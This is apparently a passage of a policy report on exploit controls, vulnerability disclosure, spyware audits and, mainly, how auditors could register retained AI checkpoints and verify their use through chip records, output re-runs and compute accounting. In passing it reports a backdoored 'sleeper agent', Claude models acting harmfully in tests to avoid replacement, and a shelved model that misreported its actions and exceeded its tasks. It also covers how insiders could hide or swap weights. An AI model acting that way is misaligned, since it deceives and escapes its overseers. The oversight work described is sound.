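A set of iPhone exploits called Coruna shows how far such tools can spread. Google's researchers first saw a surveillance company's customer using it in February 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. By July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on Ukrainian websites, and by December it was on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that L3Harris had probably built the tools. Prosecutors have not said which exploits Williams sold, so any connection between Coruna and his thefts is unproven.

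Trenchant could have made the theft harder by requiring two people to approve each use of a portable drive and by having the system log the hash of every file written to the drive. Someone who did not report to the general manager, such as someone at L3Harris or a government customer, should also have received a copy of the log.

### Deciding whether to keep a flaw secret

Besides controlling who has a flaw, a government has to decide whether to keep it at all. A flaw that helps American spies read a foreign official's messages may also leave American hospitals open to attack. The US government weighs these interests, or "equities", in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

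The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. Its board includes the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. A charter published in 2017 also gives seats to the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office.

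An agency that finds a zero-day submits a description and recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret. The other agencies have five days to say how each choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes. An agency told to disclose a flaw has seven business days to do so. Each year the board reviews every flaw it has kept secret, and it reviews a flaw within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using it.

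Under the charter, the board must consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm an attack could cause and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against the flaw's value to intelligence agencies, police and the armed forces. It also considers the effect on relations with companies and other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

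The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or warning only selected organisations.

An agency can exclude a flaw from this review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. It must still report the flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded. The exemption for purchases is more worrying, because a seller who wants to keep selling the same flaw has good reason to insist on secrecy, and those are the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have.

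The public record is a single page, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 came from earlier years. The office does not know how many of the 39 the makers have fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

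Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed. If exactly 90 per cent of new submissions had led to disclosure in 2023, the 29 disclosures would mean that agencies submitted about 32 flaws and the government kept three. Outsiders cannot check this, because the appendix does not give the number reviewed or kept. The percentage also would not cover flaws that agencies excluded from review.

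Critics object that only government agencies take part and that no independent body oversees their decisions. An aide to Wyden says the public can't tell how often agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, doubts that the board can estimate the risks well. Even Microsoft, where she used to work, finds it hard to know which medical devices or banking machines contain a particular piece of its code.

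Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended keeping some flaws secret. He wrote that the government could use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). This is a good reason to keep certain flaws secret, but not to withhold how many the government keeps, because an adversary would learn very little about any one flaw from an annual total.

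Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, has said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), and not in the way the charter required. Only the duty to report to Congress is in law. The rest of the VEP is policy, which a president could change after notifying the intelligence committees.

AI tools that find flaws quickly will probably strain the government's process for deciding which flaws to keep. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the coming flood of discoveries requires changes to that process. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearing house in which agencies and companies use AI to find and repair flaws (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Gold Eagle may shorten the useful life of some secret exploits, but it does not check the government's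 own stock.

### Export exceptions for people who repair flaws

Export rules have to let defenders share the same information that an attacker would buy. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, extended those controls to software for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion tools, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop such tools. Researchers protested that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product.

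The members responded in 2017 by adding two exceptions to the controls on technical knowledge. One covers vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The other covers cyber incident response, which means giving the people dealing with an attack the information they need. The United States adopted both in 2022.

These exceptions depend on use and have no limit on quantity. The exporter decides whether one applies without having to ask first, but the authorities can still check afterwards. An auditor could ask for the message to the software's maker, the maker's reply and the eventual fix. A sale to an exploit broker would not qualify, because the broker isn't responsible for fixing the software.

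A genuine report can still reach a government that wants to use the flaw. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days. A researcher who tells a Chinese company about a flaw has used the exception properly, but may also have informed the Chinese state before a patch exists.

The United States has a broader licence exception for many other security exports. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission. A spy agency normally lacks that permission, unlike a company hired to test a bank's defences.

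### Checking a spyware customer's declared use

Companies that sell spyware to governments usually say it is for investigating terrorism and serious crime. Before a sale, a careful seller looks at the buyer's laws and human rights record, obtains an export licence, and has the buyer promise in writing to use the product only for stated purposes. Afterwards the seller can investigate complaints, ask to see the system's logs, and switch the product off if the buyer has broken the contract.

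How much a seller can see depends on the product's design. The Israeli company NSO Group has long said that its customers choose their targets and operate its Pegasus spyware themselves. WhatsApp, which sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, argued in 2024 that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. If so, NSO was well placed to record the numbers.

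Paragon, another company founded in Israel, lost a customer because it could not check a complaint. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people, including journalists, that someone had targeted them with Paragon's Graphite spyware. One was Francesco Cancellato, an Italian news editor. Paragon had sold Graphite to Italian intelligence agencies under terms that banned using it against journalists.

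Each use of Graphite left a log entry that the customer could not delete. But the customer controlled the server that held the log, and Paragon had no access to it, according to an Italian parliamentary committee that examined the agencies' records. Paragon said it had offered the government a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts when the government declined. Italian officials objected to the offer on security grounds.

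The committee reported in June 2025 that the agencies had lawfully used Graphite on some activists, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. A week later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, said it had found traces of Graphite on the phones of two other journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague. By the end of 2025 no authority had publicly established who was responsible.

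The committee could inspect only Italian agencies, so it could not rule out that a foreign customer was responsible. Paragon knew all its customers but could not read their logs. Paragon could have prepared for such a complaint by naming an independent examiner in every contract, with the right to search the customer's logs for a particular phone number.

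## Registering retained AI checkpoints

AI developers keep many more models than they release. During training they regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment, and some checkpoints stay in storage for years. A stored checkpoint does nothing until someone loads it onto AI chips, but anyone who can copy the file can run it elsewhere or train it further. An auditor could use a register to see which checkpoints a developer has kept and why.

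### What developers keep

The first and most expensive stage of training produces a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to refuse dangerous requests. Developers keep it so they can build later products from it without repeating that stage.

Developers also train versions that comply with every request, often called "helpful-only" models. Testers need these because if the released version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge. A helpful-only model would be especially useful to a thief because the developer has already removed the refusals.

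Some researchers deliberately give a model a flaw to study the flaw or check whether their tests can detect it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes Anthropic's "sleeper agent", which behaved well during evaluation and badly afterwards. A model like this needs a clear label because many tests would not distinguish it from an ordinary one.

A developer may also keep a model that it decided not to release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was less truthful than its predecessor about what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It was also better at finishing complex tasks, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes, so OpenAI had good reason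 to keep it. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI expects to train the model's base further with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and make new GPT-6 models from it. OpenAI also plans to look for the cause of the faults.

Those plans probably involve at least two checkpoints. Researchers looking for the cause need the faulty model, while engineers building a successor need the base model. An auditor who read only that OpenAI had "shelved" the model might assume nobody was using it, even though one checkpoint is under study and the other is in daily use.

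The number of products is also a poor guide to the number of checkpoints. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are one model under different safeguards. In early June 2026, only a group of trusted partners could use Mythos (Fortune, 2026). If the safeguards are filters that run outside the model, both products can use the same stored weights, and someone who stole the weights would get neither set of filters.

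Developers also keep models they have retired. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to bring old models back for researchers and for users who miss them. It also hopes that gentler retirement will make models less likely to act harmfully to avoid being replaced, as some Claude models did in fictional test scenarios when they had no other recourse. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own.

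Retired models can remain in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A retired model's weights normally stay inside the company, but paying users can still use Claude Opus 3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

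### An entry, field by field

No standard form for such a register exists, but nine fields would cover what an auditor needs. The invented example below describes a helpful-only version of a released model called Larch 4.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hash | One SHA-256 hash covering 160 files, 800 gigabytes in total |
| Origin | Trained from entry 31, the Larch 4 base model, on 2–9 May 2026; training log attached |
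| Measured dangerous capabilities | June 2026, safeguards off: solved 9 of 20 hacking tasks; answered 71% of questions on a virology test. Chemistry not tested |
| Declared purpose | Measure every three months what Larch 4 could do if someone removed its refusals |
| Permitted operations | Run three named sets of tests, offline. No further training, and no use of its answers to train other models |
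| Custodians | Two named engineers; the head of security approves each use |
| Locations | Data centre A; encrypted backup in data centre B; temporary copies on one test cluster, wiped after each run |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or 30 days after Larch 4 leaves the market if that comes first |
| Derivatives | Entry 58, a compressed copy for cheaper tests |

The hash identifies the exact files, and a machine that reads a gigabyte a second could recalculate it in about 13 minutes. But engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory. At one byte each, this model's 400 billion weights would take up 400 gigabytes, half the original size. The smaller copy would behave almost identically but have a completely different hash. The register therefore has to list that hash too, or an auditor who searched only for the first one would miss the smaller copy.

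A checkpoint's origin is harder to check than its identity. Aguirre and Millet point out that training twice with the same code and data can give different weights, so an auditor can't confirm a model's history by repeating the training, even if she could afford to. They describe a prototype, AICert, which uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the machine's software as the machine starts, then ties the training data and instructions to the resulting weights. If someone changes any of these, the certificate no longer matches.

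AICert worked only for fine-tuning (short further training of an existing model), on one company's cloud and with data that was publicly available online. No third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could use it to attest that fine-tuning introduced no hidden flaw, but they also list detecting poisoned data as an unsolved problem. The second statement is safer to rely on, because a certificate can prove which data someone used but not that the data were harmless. It also can't prove that nobody later trained a second, unregistered model.

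The capability field should record when the checkpoint was tested, which tests were used and whether safeguards were off. Old weights can become more useful when people write better software around them, so a score from 2024 may understate what the same file can do in 2026. The field must allow "not tested" as an answer, because a blank could be mistaken for a low score.

The purpose should be as specific as the one in the anthrax laboratory's declaration. Under the invented entry, an auditor who visits in late December 2026 should find three sets of results, for June, September and December. If the stated purpose were only "safety research", the developer would not have committed to producing anything the auditor could look for.

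The list of permitted operations needs to cover uses of the model's answers as well as its weights. A team could obey a ban on training the model further and still collect a million of its answers to train another model, which would pass on some of the dangerous knowledge.

The custodian who approves each use should not be on the team that wants to use the model. The developer also has to list custodians elsewhere, such as a government institute that received a copy for testing.

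A checkpoint's locations change quickly, because an engineer makes a new copy each time she loads the model on another machine. The register can list a test cluster as one location if staff wipe it after each run. Staff are more likely to forget to register backups, since these run automatically.

The register can give storage and use separate expiry dates, which makes expiry compatible with a promise like Anthropic's to keep weights indefinitely. Anthropic could keep a retired model's weights for as long as the company exists, while permission to run them would lapse every year unless someone renewed it. The register should also state who takes custody of the weights if the company closes.

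### Which checkpoints need an entry

A long training run may save hundreds of checkpoints, most of which engineers keep only so they can restart after a crash. Registering each one separately would be like listing every tube of working stock in a pathogen laboratory. A developer could instead make one entry for the whole run. A checkpoint would get its own entry if anyone used it for something other than resuming the run, or if it still existed 30 days after the run ended.

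To look for missing entries, an auditor could list every collection of files in the storage system larger than, say, 50 gigabytes and compare the list with the register. This would be good at finding forgotten checkpoints but much worse at finding hidden ones, since an insider could split the files, encrypt them or keep them on a system the auditor doesn't know about.

A derivative is a model made from a checkpoint by further training, compression or imitation of its answers. It should get its own entry if any of these is true:

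- It can do something dangerous that its parent can't, or it refuses less.
- It has a different purpose or different permitted operations.
- Someone outside the developer holds it.

The compressed copy of the helpful-only Larch 4 needs its own entry, number 58, because staff use it for a different set of tests. If they ran only the three sets that its parent's entry permits, a line in that entry would be enough.

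Regulators use the amount of computing as a test for whole models, and the same test would work at least for fine-tuned checkpoints, if each checkpoint's total includes its parent's training. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or material modification by the developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a base model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a team spent 10²³ more to remove its refusals, the resulting model would still be well over the threshold.

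The compute threshold works badly for models trained to imitate others. Suppose another team uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a smaller model from scratch on the first model's answers. That is a fifth of the threshold, so the new model would probably fall outside the law even if it had acquired the first model's most dangerous knowledge. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a derivative has changed. Removing the refusals took 10²³ operations, about 0.03 per cent of the original training compute.

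A register that links each checkpoint to its parent and children helps when a developer finds a fault. If OpenAI traces GPT-6.1 Astra's faults to its base, every new model built from that base needs testing. If the faults came from later training, the other models built from the base may be fine. Without these links, the company would have to rely on people's memories to identify which models share the base.

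### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

When an entry expires, the developer can delete the files, or destroy the key if the files were stored encrypted. An auditor can verify deletion at a particular location, for example by sending a disk enough random data to fill it and then requesting all of it back, because a disk full of random data has no room left for the files.

But she can do this only for the disks she knows about. A copy may survive in an old backup, on an outside tester's machine, or with a thief. The people who watched South Africa destroy its smallpox DNA had the same difficulty, and weights are much easier to copy than DNA. A developer that still has the base model and the training data could also make a near-equivalent model in a few days.

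The auditor can certify that the developer deleted every registered copy on a given date and that the export logs list no others, but she shouldn't certify that the model no longer exists. The developer should keep the model's registry entry and hash after deletion, so that anyone who later finds an exact copy can identify it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a register like this one. The nearest requirement is in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, and companies choose whether to sign it.

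The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A deliberately flawed model that never leaves the laboratory would normally qualify. However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cautions that keeping a model in-house does not necessarily put it outside the Act's scope. A recital to the Act leaves out models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that keeps an unreleased model to help run a product it sells might therefore be covered.

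Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to protect the weights of their most capable models until they publish or securely delete them. Models weaker than one that anybody can already download are exempt. For unreleased weights, the code calls for a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations where the developer stores them, or an equally protective measure. Such a registry would supply one of the nine fields, but it would not record why the developer keeps a model, what staff may do with it or when permission ends.

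California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. But the detailed report on a particular model is due only when the developer deploys it, so a shelved model may never have one. The law also counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that loses a copy of its most dangerous model may have nothing to report under this part of California law. By contrast, an American laboratory must immediately report the loss of even one vial of a select agent.

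New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires registration of developers rather than models. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register through a state portal, explain how they protect unreleased weights, and submit a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

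Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of safety compliance, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes. These audits could become the best legal opportunity to introduce a register, because an auditor who has to confirm that a developer protects its unreleased models will want to know which models those are. But if the developer's safety framework barely covers stored checkpoints, the auditor may have little to check.

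Lawmakers may go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for new legislation, including security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

### Who could audit the register

An internal audit team is the easiest to set up. It belongs to the company but reports to the board, so it does not depend on the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what such a team could audit into the model's own behaviour, the systems around the model, and the company's decisions about it. Weight security and access to unreleased models belong to the second category. Ordinary computer-security auditors already have most of the skills needed to check both, and their findings stay valid longer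 than the results of tests of a model's behaviour.

A systems auditor can confirm who opened a checkpoint file. A checkpoint register would also need someone who understands evaluations to judge whether the capability scores are believable, and someone to ask who decided to keep the model.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit function. Employees know the company and can review sensitive files without sending them elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that they judge their own company impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works, and sharing secrets with it is risky. In the mixed arrangement, an internal head of audit brings in specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues prefer to keep an internal head of audit for this flexibility. The mixed arrangement also suits a register well, since employees could check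 the checkpoints' locations while outside specialists checked a sample of purposes and test results.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who came once a year, as is standard in other industries, would find three new models and their derivatives. Software could recheck the hashes every night, and people could do a full review once a year. The company could also order an extra review when it shelves a model or suspects a theft. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a limited review of that kind takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow to catch a thief but fast enough to decide what should happen to a shelved model.

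The White House accord of September 2026 could bring in an outside auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and combines internal controls with audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the government to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

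Under the accord, the auditor monitors "model safety", and the controls described so far are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Both concern running models, so the audit might never cover a helpful-only checkpoint in storage. The board committee could fix this by asking the auditor to start with a list of every model the company holds. Otherwise, she will examine only the ones that staff happen to mention.

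Evaluators who work inside the laboratory are a third possibility. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there every week could pick a register entry at random and ask to see the files that afternoon, before anyone had time to change or remove them. She would also hear about new checkpoints from staff months before they appeared in a report. But the company controls her badge and computer account, so an agreement needs to specify what she may see and whom she tells if the company refuses.

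### Cost, secrecy and independence

Developers could object that a register would slow them down. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits take up the time of the engineers and safety staff who have to answer questions. The burden of the paperwork alone looks small. Maintaining 200 entries at two hours each per year would take 400 hours, less than a quarter of one employee's time. Measuring dangerous capabilities takes far more work. A developer could avoid most of that work by reusing a parent model's scores for its derivatives, except where a change was likely to make the derivative more dangerous.

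Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a thief who obtained a complete register would learn which models are worth stealing and where they are. The company should store the locations separately and show a regulator only the hashes, purposes and dates. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors could read sensitive records in a "clean room" on the company's premises, using its equipment, or have access only for a limited time.

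Auditors can also work without seeing the most sensitive material. When METR, an independent group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions. This protects secrets well, but the result depends on the answers being true. For a register, an auditor should insist on recalculating at least a few hashes herself, which she can do without learning how the model works.

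The objection about independence applies to every candidate, since the company pays the internal team and the external auditor and decides what an embedded evaluator can see. An outside firm may also hope to sell the company other services. Independence failed badly in Trenchant's inquiry into its stolen exploits, where the thief supervised the investigator.

It helps if the auditor reports to the board and if nobody audits controls they recently designed. A government could do more by choosing the auditor itself, or by requiring her to report directly to a regulator when a company refuses her access. The accord's terms published so far include neither measure. Even an auditor who depends on the company can still make lying riskier, because a later, more independent auditor can check a false entry that has a date and a hash.

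## Verifying what a retained checkpoint is used for

A register entry lists the permitted uses of a checkpoint, but an auditor still has to find out how staff have used it. Besides reading the company's records, she can examine the AI chips that run the model. The chips have a known capacity and draw measurable power, so she can try to account for their computing time much as a nuclear inspector accounts for plutonium.

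Most research on this subject concerns treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A company that tests one stored model four times a year uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. Some of the treaty methods are therefore poorly suited to this case, while others are easier to apply because the auditor can enter the building.

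### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and divided the task in two. The auditor checks that the declarations are true and the declared uses are within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. This applies the nuclear inspectors' distinction between correctness and completeness to computing. Each half contains two questions. The table's right-hand column applies all four to the helpful-only version of Larch 4, the invented model that staff may use only for three named sets of tests.

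| Question | Under a treaty | For one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared jobs happen as described? | Did the state train and run the models it says it did? | Did this checkpoint produce these test results? |
| Were they allowed? | Did the models pass the agreed safety tests? | Did every job belong to one of the three sets? |
| Did the known chips do anything else? | Was there room for a large secret training run? | Did anyone ask the model other questions? |
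| Did unknown chips take part? | Is there a hidden data centre? | Is there a copy of the weights somewhere else? |

The last question changes most, because a copy of a model is easier to hide than a data centre. A hidden data centre needs a building, a power supply and thousands of chips that someone has to buy, while a copy of Larch 4 takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on one hard drive.

Baker and colleagues proposed six "layers" of verification, each meant to be enough on its own to answer all four questions. Three depend on equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The proposal is a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and much of the technology it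 describes did not exist when it was written.

The layers that depend on people are the quickest to set up. They work best on big projects, such as GPT-4, for which OpenAI named 287 contributors, any of whom might have reported a violation. Baker and colleagues doubted that these layers would be reliable for small uses, because they need so few people. The Larch 4 entry, for example, names only two engineers and a head of security, and a group that small can keep misuse secret. A company should still give staff a safe way to report misuse, since this takes little effort.

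### Did the declared jobs happen?

An auditor could confirm a job using a record signed by the chip that ran it. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record the hash of the weights, the input and the output, and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. The auditor could then match each test result to a checkpoint in the register. If the owner also could not switch the software off, it would be hard to run a job without leaving a record, so the records would also help the auditor detect undeclared jobs.

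The auditor has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and such features have been broken before. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, despite its high security certification. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion, a serious obstacle to a treaty, while replacing 512 would cost about $15 million. A national regulator may also be willing to trust a chip designer in its own country, though a rival state would not.

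A limited open-source version of these signed records exists. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute tried a related feature, confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data without showing each other that data. But the full system, in which the owner cannot skip a record, is still only an outline. Its software would have to recognise a model's weights even if someone had disguised them.

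An auditor who doesn't trust the chips can re-run some of the jobs. The company declares each job's input, checkpoint, settings and output, and the auditor repeats a random selection on machines she controls. If staff used a different checkpoint, the outputs should differ. She relies only on her own machines, but the company must either trust her with the weights or let her work on its premises.

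Honest re-runs can also differ from the original, which makes checking difficult. Chips round off numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the chips are handling at once. Even a correct computation may therefore not match the original bit for bit (*Hawkeye*, 2026). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

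Their own method tolerates these differences. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. If the company and the auditor start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so only rounding can separate them. The auditor feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than writing it. At each position she calculates:

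gap = her token's total − the company's token's total

The gap is zero if she would have chosen the same token, small if rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and large if the company's token was unlikely to be chosen. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When they secretly compressed a model's weights to four bits each, the method distinguished it from an honest copy almost perfectly after 300 tokens. The method was weaker when the two sides used different hardware, and on the largest model it had trouble detecting a slight increase in "temperature", the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The software is public, and the company only has to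 keep its outputs and seeds.

Staff who misuse a helpful-only checkpoint would probably declare that they had used the released version. The researchers deliberately introduced wrong settings, such as compression or a false seed, but did not test swapping one checkpoint for a close relative. The two versions of Larch 4 might produce nearly the same tokens on an everyday prompt, so an auditor who suspects a swap should concentrate on prompts that the released version would refuse.

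Exact matching is possible if the company records more. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that repeated runs were identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software, and the number of requests in each batch stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one test on a small model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly.

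Rounding can then serve as evidence, because slipping a secret request into a declared batch makes the batch bigger, which usually changes the rounding in the other answers. But batch size did not affect rounding when the models were reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected it, so rounding may show that there was an extra request but not what it contained. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips and only the running of models, so verifying a rule against further training needs other evidence.

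Checking a sample takes little computation. If 0.1 per cent of a company's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya estimated that three ordinary processors could do that many checks in a day for typical requests, and that a pessimistic case, with ten times as many checks and much longer texts, would take about 275. Both figures need multiplying by at least ten to allow for the work of imitating AI chips. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this imitation multiplies the computation needed by around 10,000. The two estimates may not describe the same task, and neither comes from a working audit.

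Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid showing the auditor the weights. The company would publish a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and anyone could check the proof. But Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days.

Sampling has the same weakness here as with vials. If ten records in a million are false, 3,200 checks have only about a 3 per cent chance of including one. For a single checkpoint, the auditor could avoid this problem by re-running every answer, since Larch 4's quarterly tests might produce only a few thousand.

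### Were the jobs allowed?

A true record can still describe a forbidden job, so a person or program has to check the content. AI companies already use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect banned uses of their products. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considered using them to enforce a treaty that halts some AI research. He expected that adding a new banned category would be easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the classifier covers every request would be very hard. Users can also disguise what they are asking. His paper lists 28 possible mechanisms and reports no tests of its own.

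A classifier of this kind would be almost useless on a helpful-only model, because the permitted tests consist largely of dangerous questions and it would flag nearly every legitimate prompt. A list of permitted questions would work better for Larch 4. Before testing starts, the company hashes each question in the three sets and gives the auditor the hashes. The company then has to explain any logged prompt whose hash is not on the list. This takes almost no effort, and the auditor never has to read the questions, but she does have to trust that the log contains every prompt.

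The list fails for tests in which the model works for hours with software tools, because each new input depends on what happened before. Someone has to read at least a sample of those sessions, and may still be unable to tell what they were for. For example, a researcher's request to look for weaknesses in a hospital's software could be worded the same way whether the researcher wanted to repair the software or attack it.

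Defensive and offensive use may differ only in what happened after the session. A defender should have a plan approved beforehand and a report sent to the software's maker afterward, and the auditor can check both against records that the researcher did not write. Scher makes a similar case for registering research plans in advance. If a forbidden experiment then takes place, either a reviewer misjudged the plan or someone deliberately bypassed the process, and the latter is hard to excuse.

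Scher also discusses letting chips run only approved models. On the test cluster, the approved list could consist of the hashes in the register. A list of approved models is safer than a list of banned ones, which would miss any altered checkpoint. The nearest precedent is the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, which he notes has a poor record.

### Did the chips have time for anything else?

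Re-running declared jobs does not reveal undeclared ones, but the auditor can check for those with compute accounting. In the version Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation.

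Sensors provide a separate check on the register. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: declared jobs seem needlessly slow, the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use looks wrong. The auditor has to trust the sensors and her own estimate of what each job should require. A treaty might require millions of sensors, but a cluster of 512 chips needs at most 512. Baker and colleagues think suitable sensors and reliable estimates both still have to be developed.

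Suppose the company keeps the helpful-only Larch 4 on a cluster of 512 chips that it uses for many kinds of safety test. These are the invented accounts for a 30-day month:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (512 chips × 24 hours × 30 days) | 368,640 |
| Declared jobs | 361,000 |
| Difference | 7,640 |
| Allowance for faults, 1.5% of capacity | 5,530 |
| Still unexplained | 2,110 |

The 2,110 unexplained chip-hours are less than 0.6 per cent of capacity. But if a running copy of Larch 4 occupies eight chips and generates 1,000 tokens a second, they would be enough for about 950 million tokens, as much text as several thousand long novels.

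That speed may be too low. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite 14,800 tokens a second for an eight-chip server running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At that rate, the unexplained time would be enough for 14 billion tokens.

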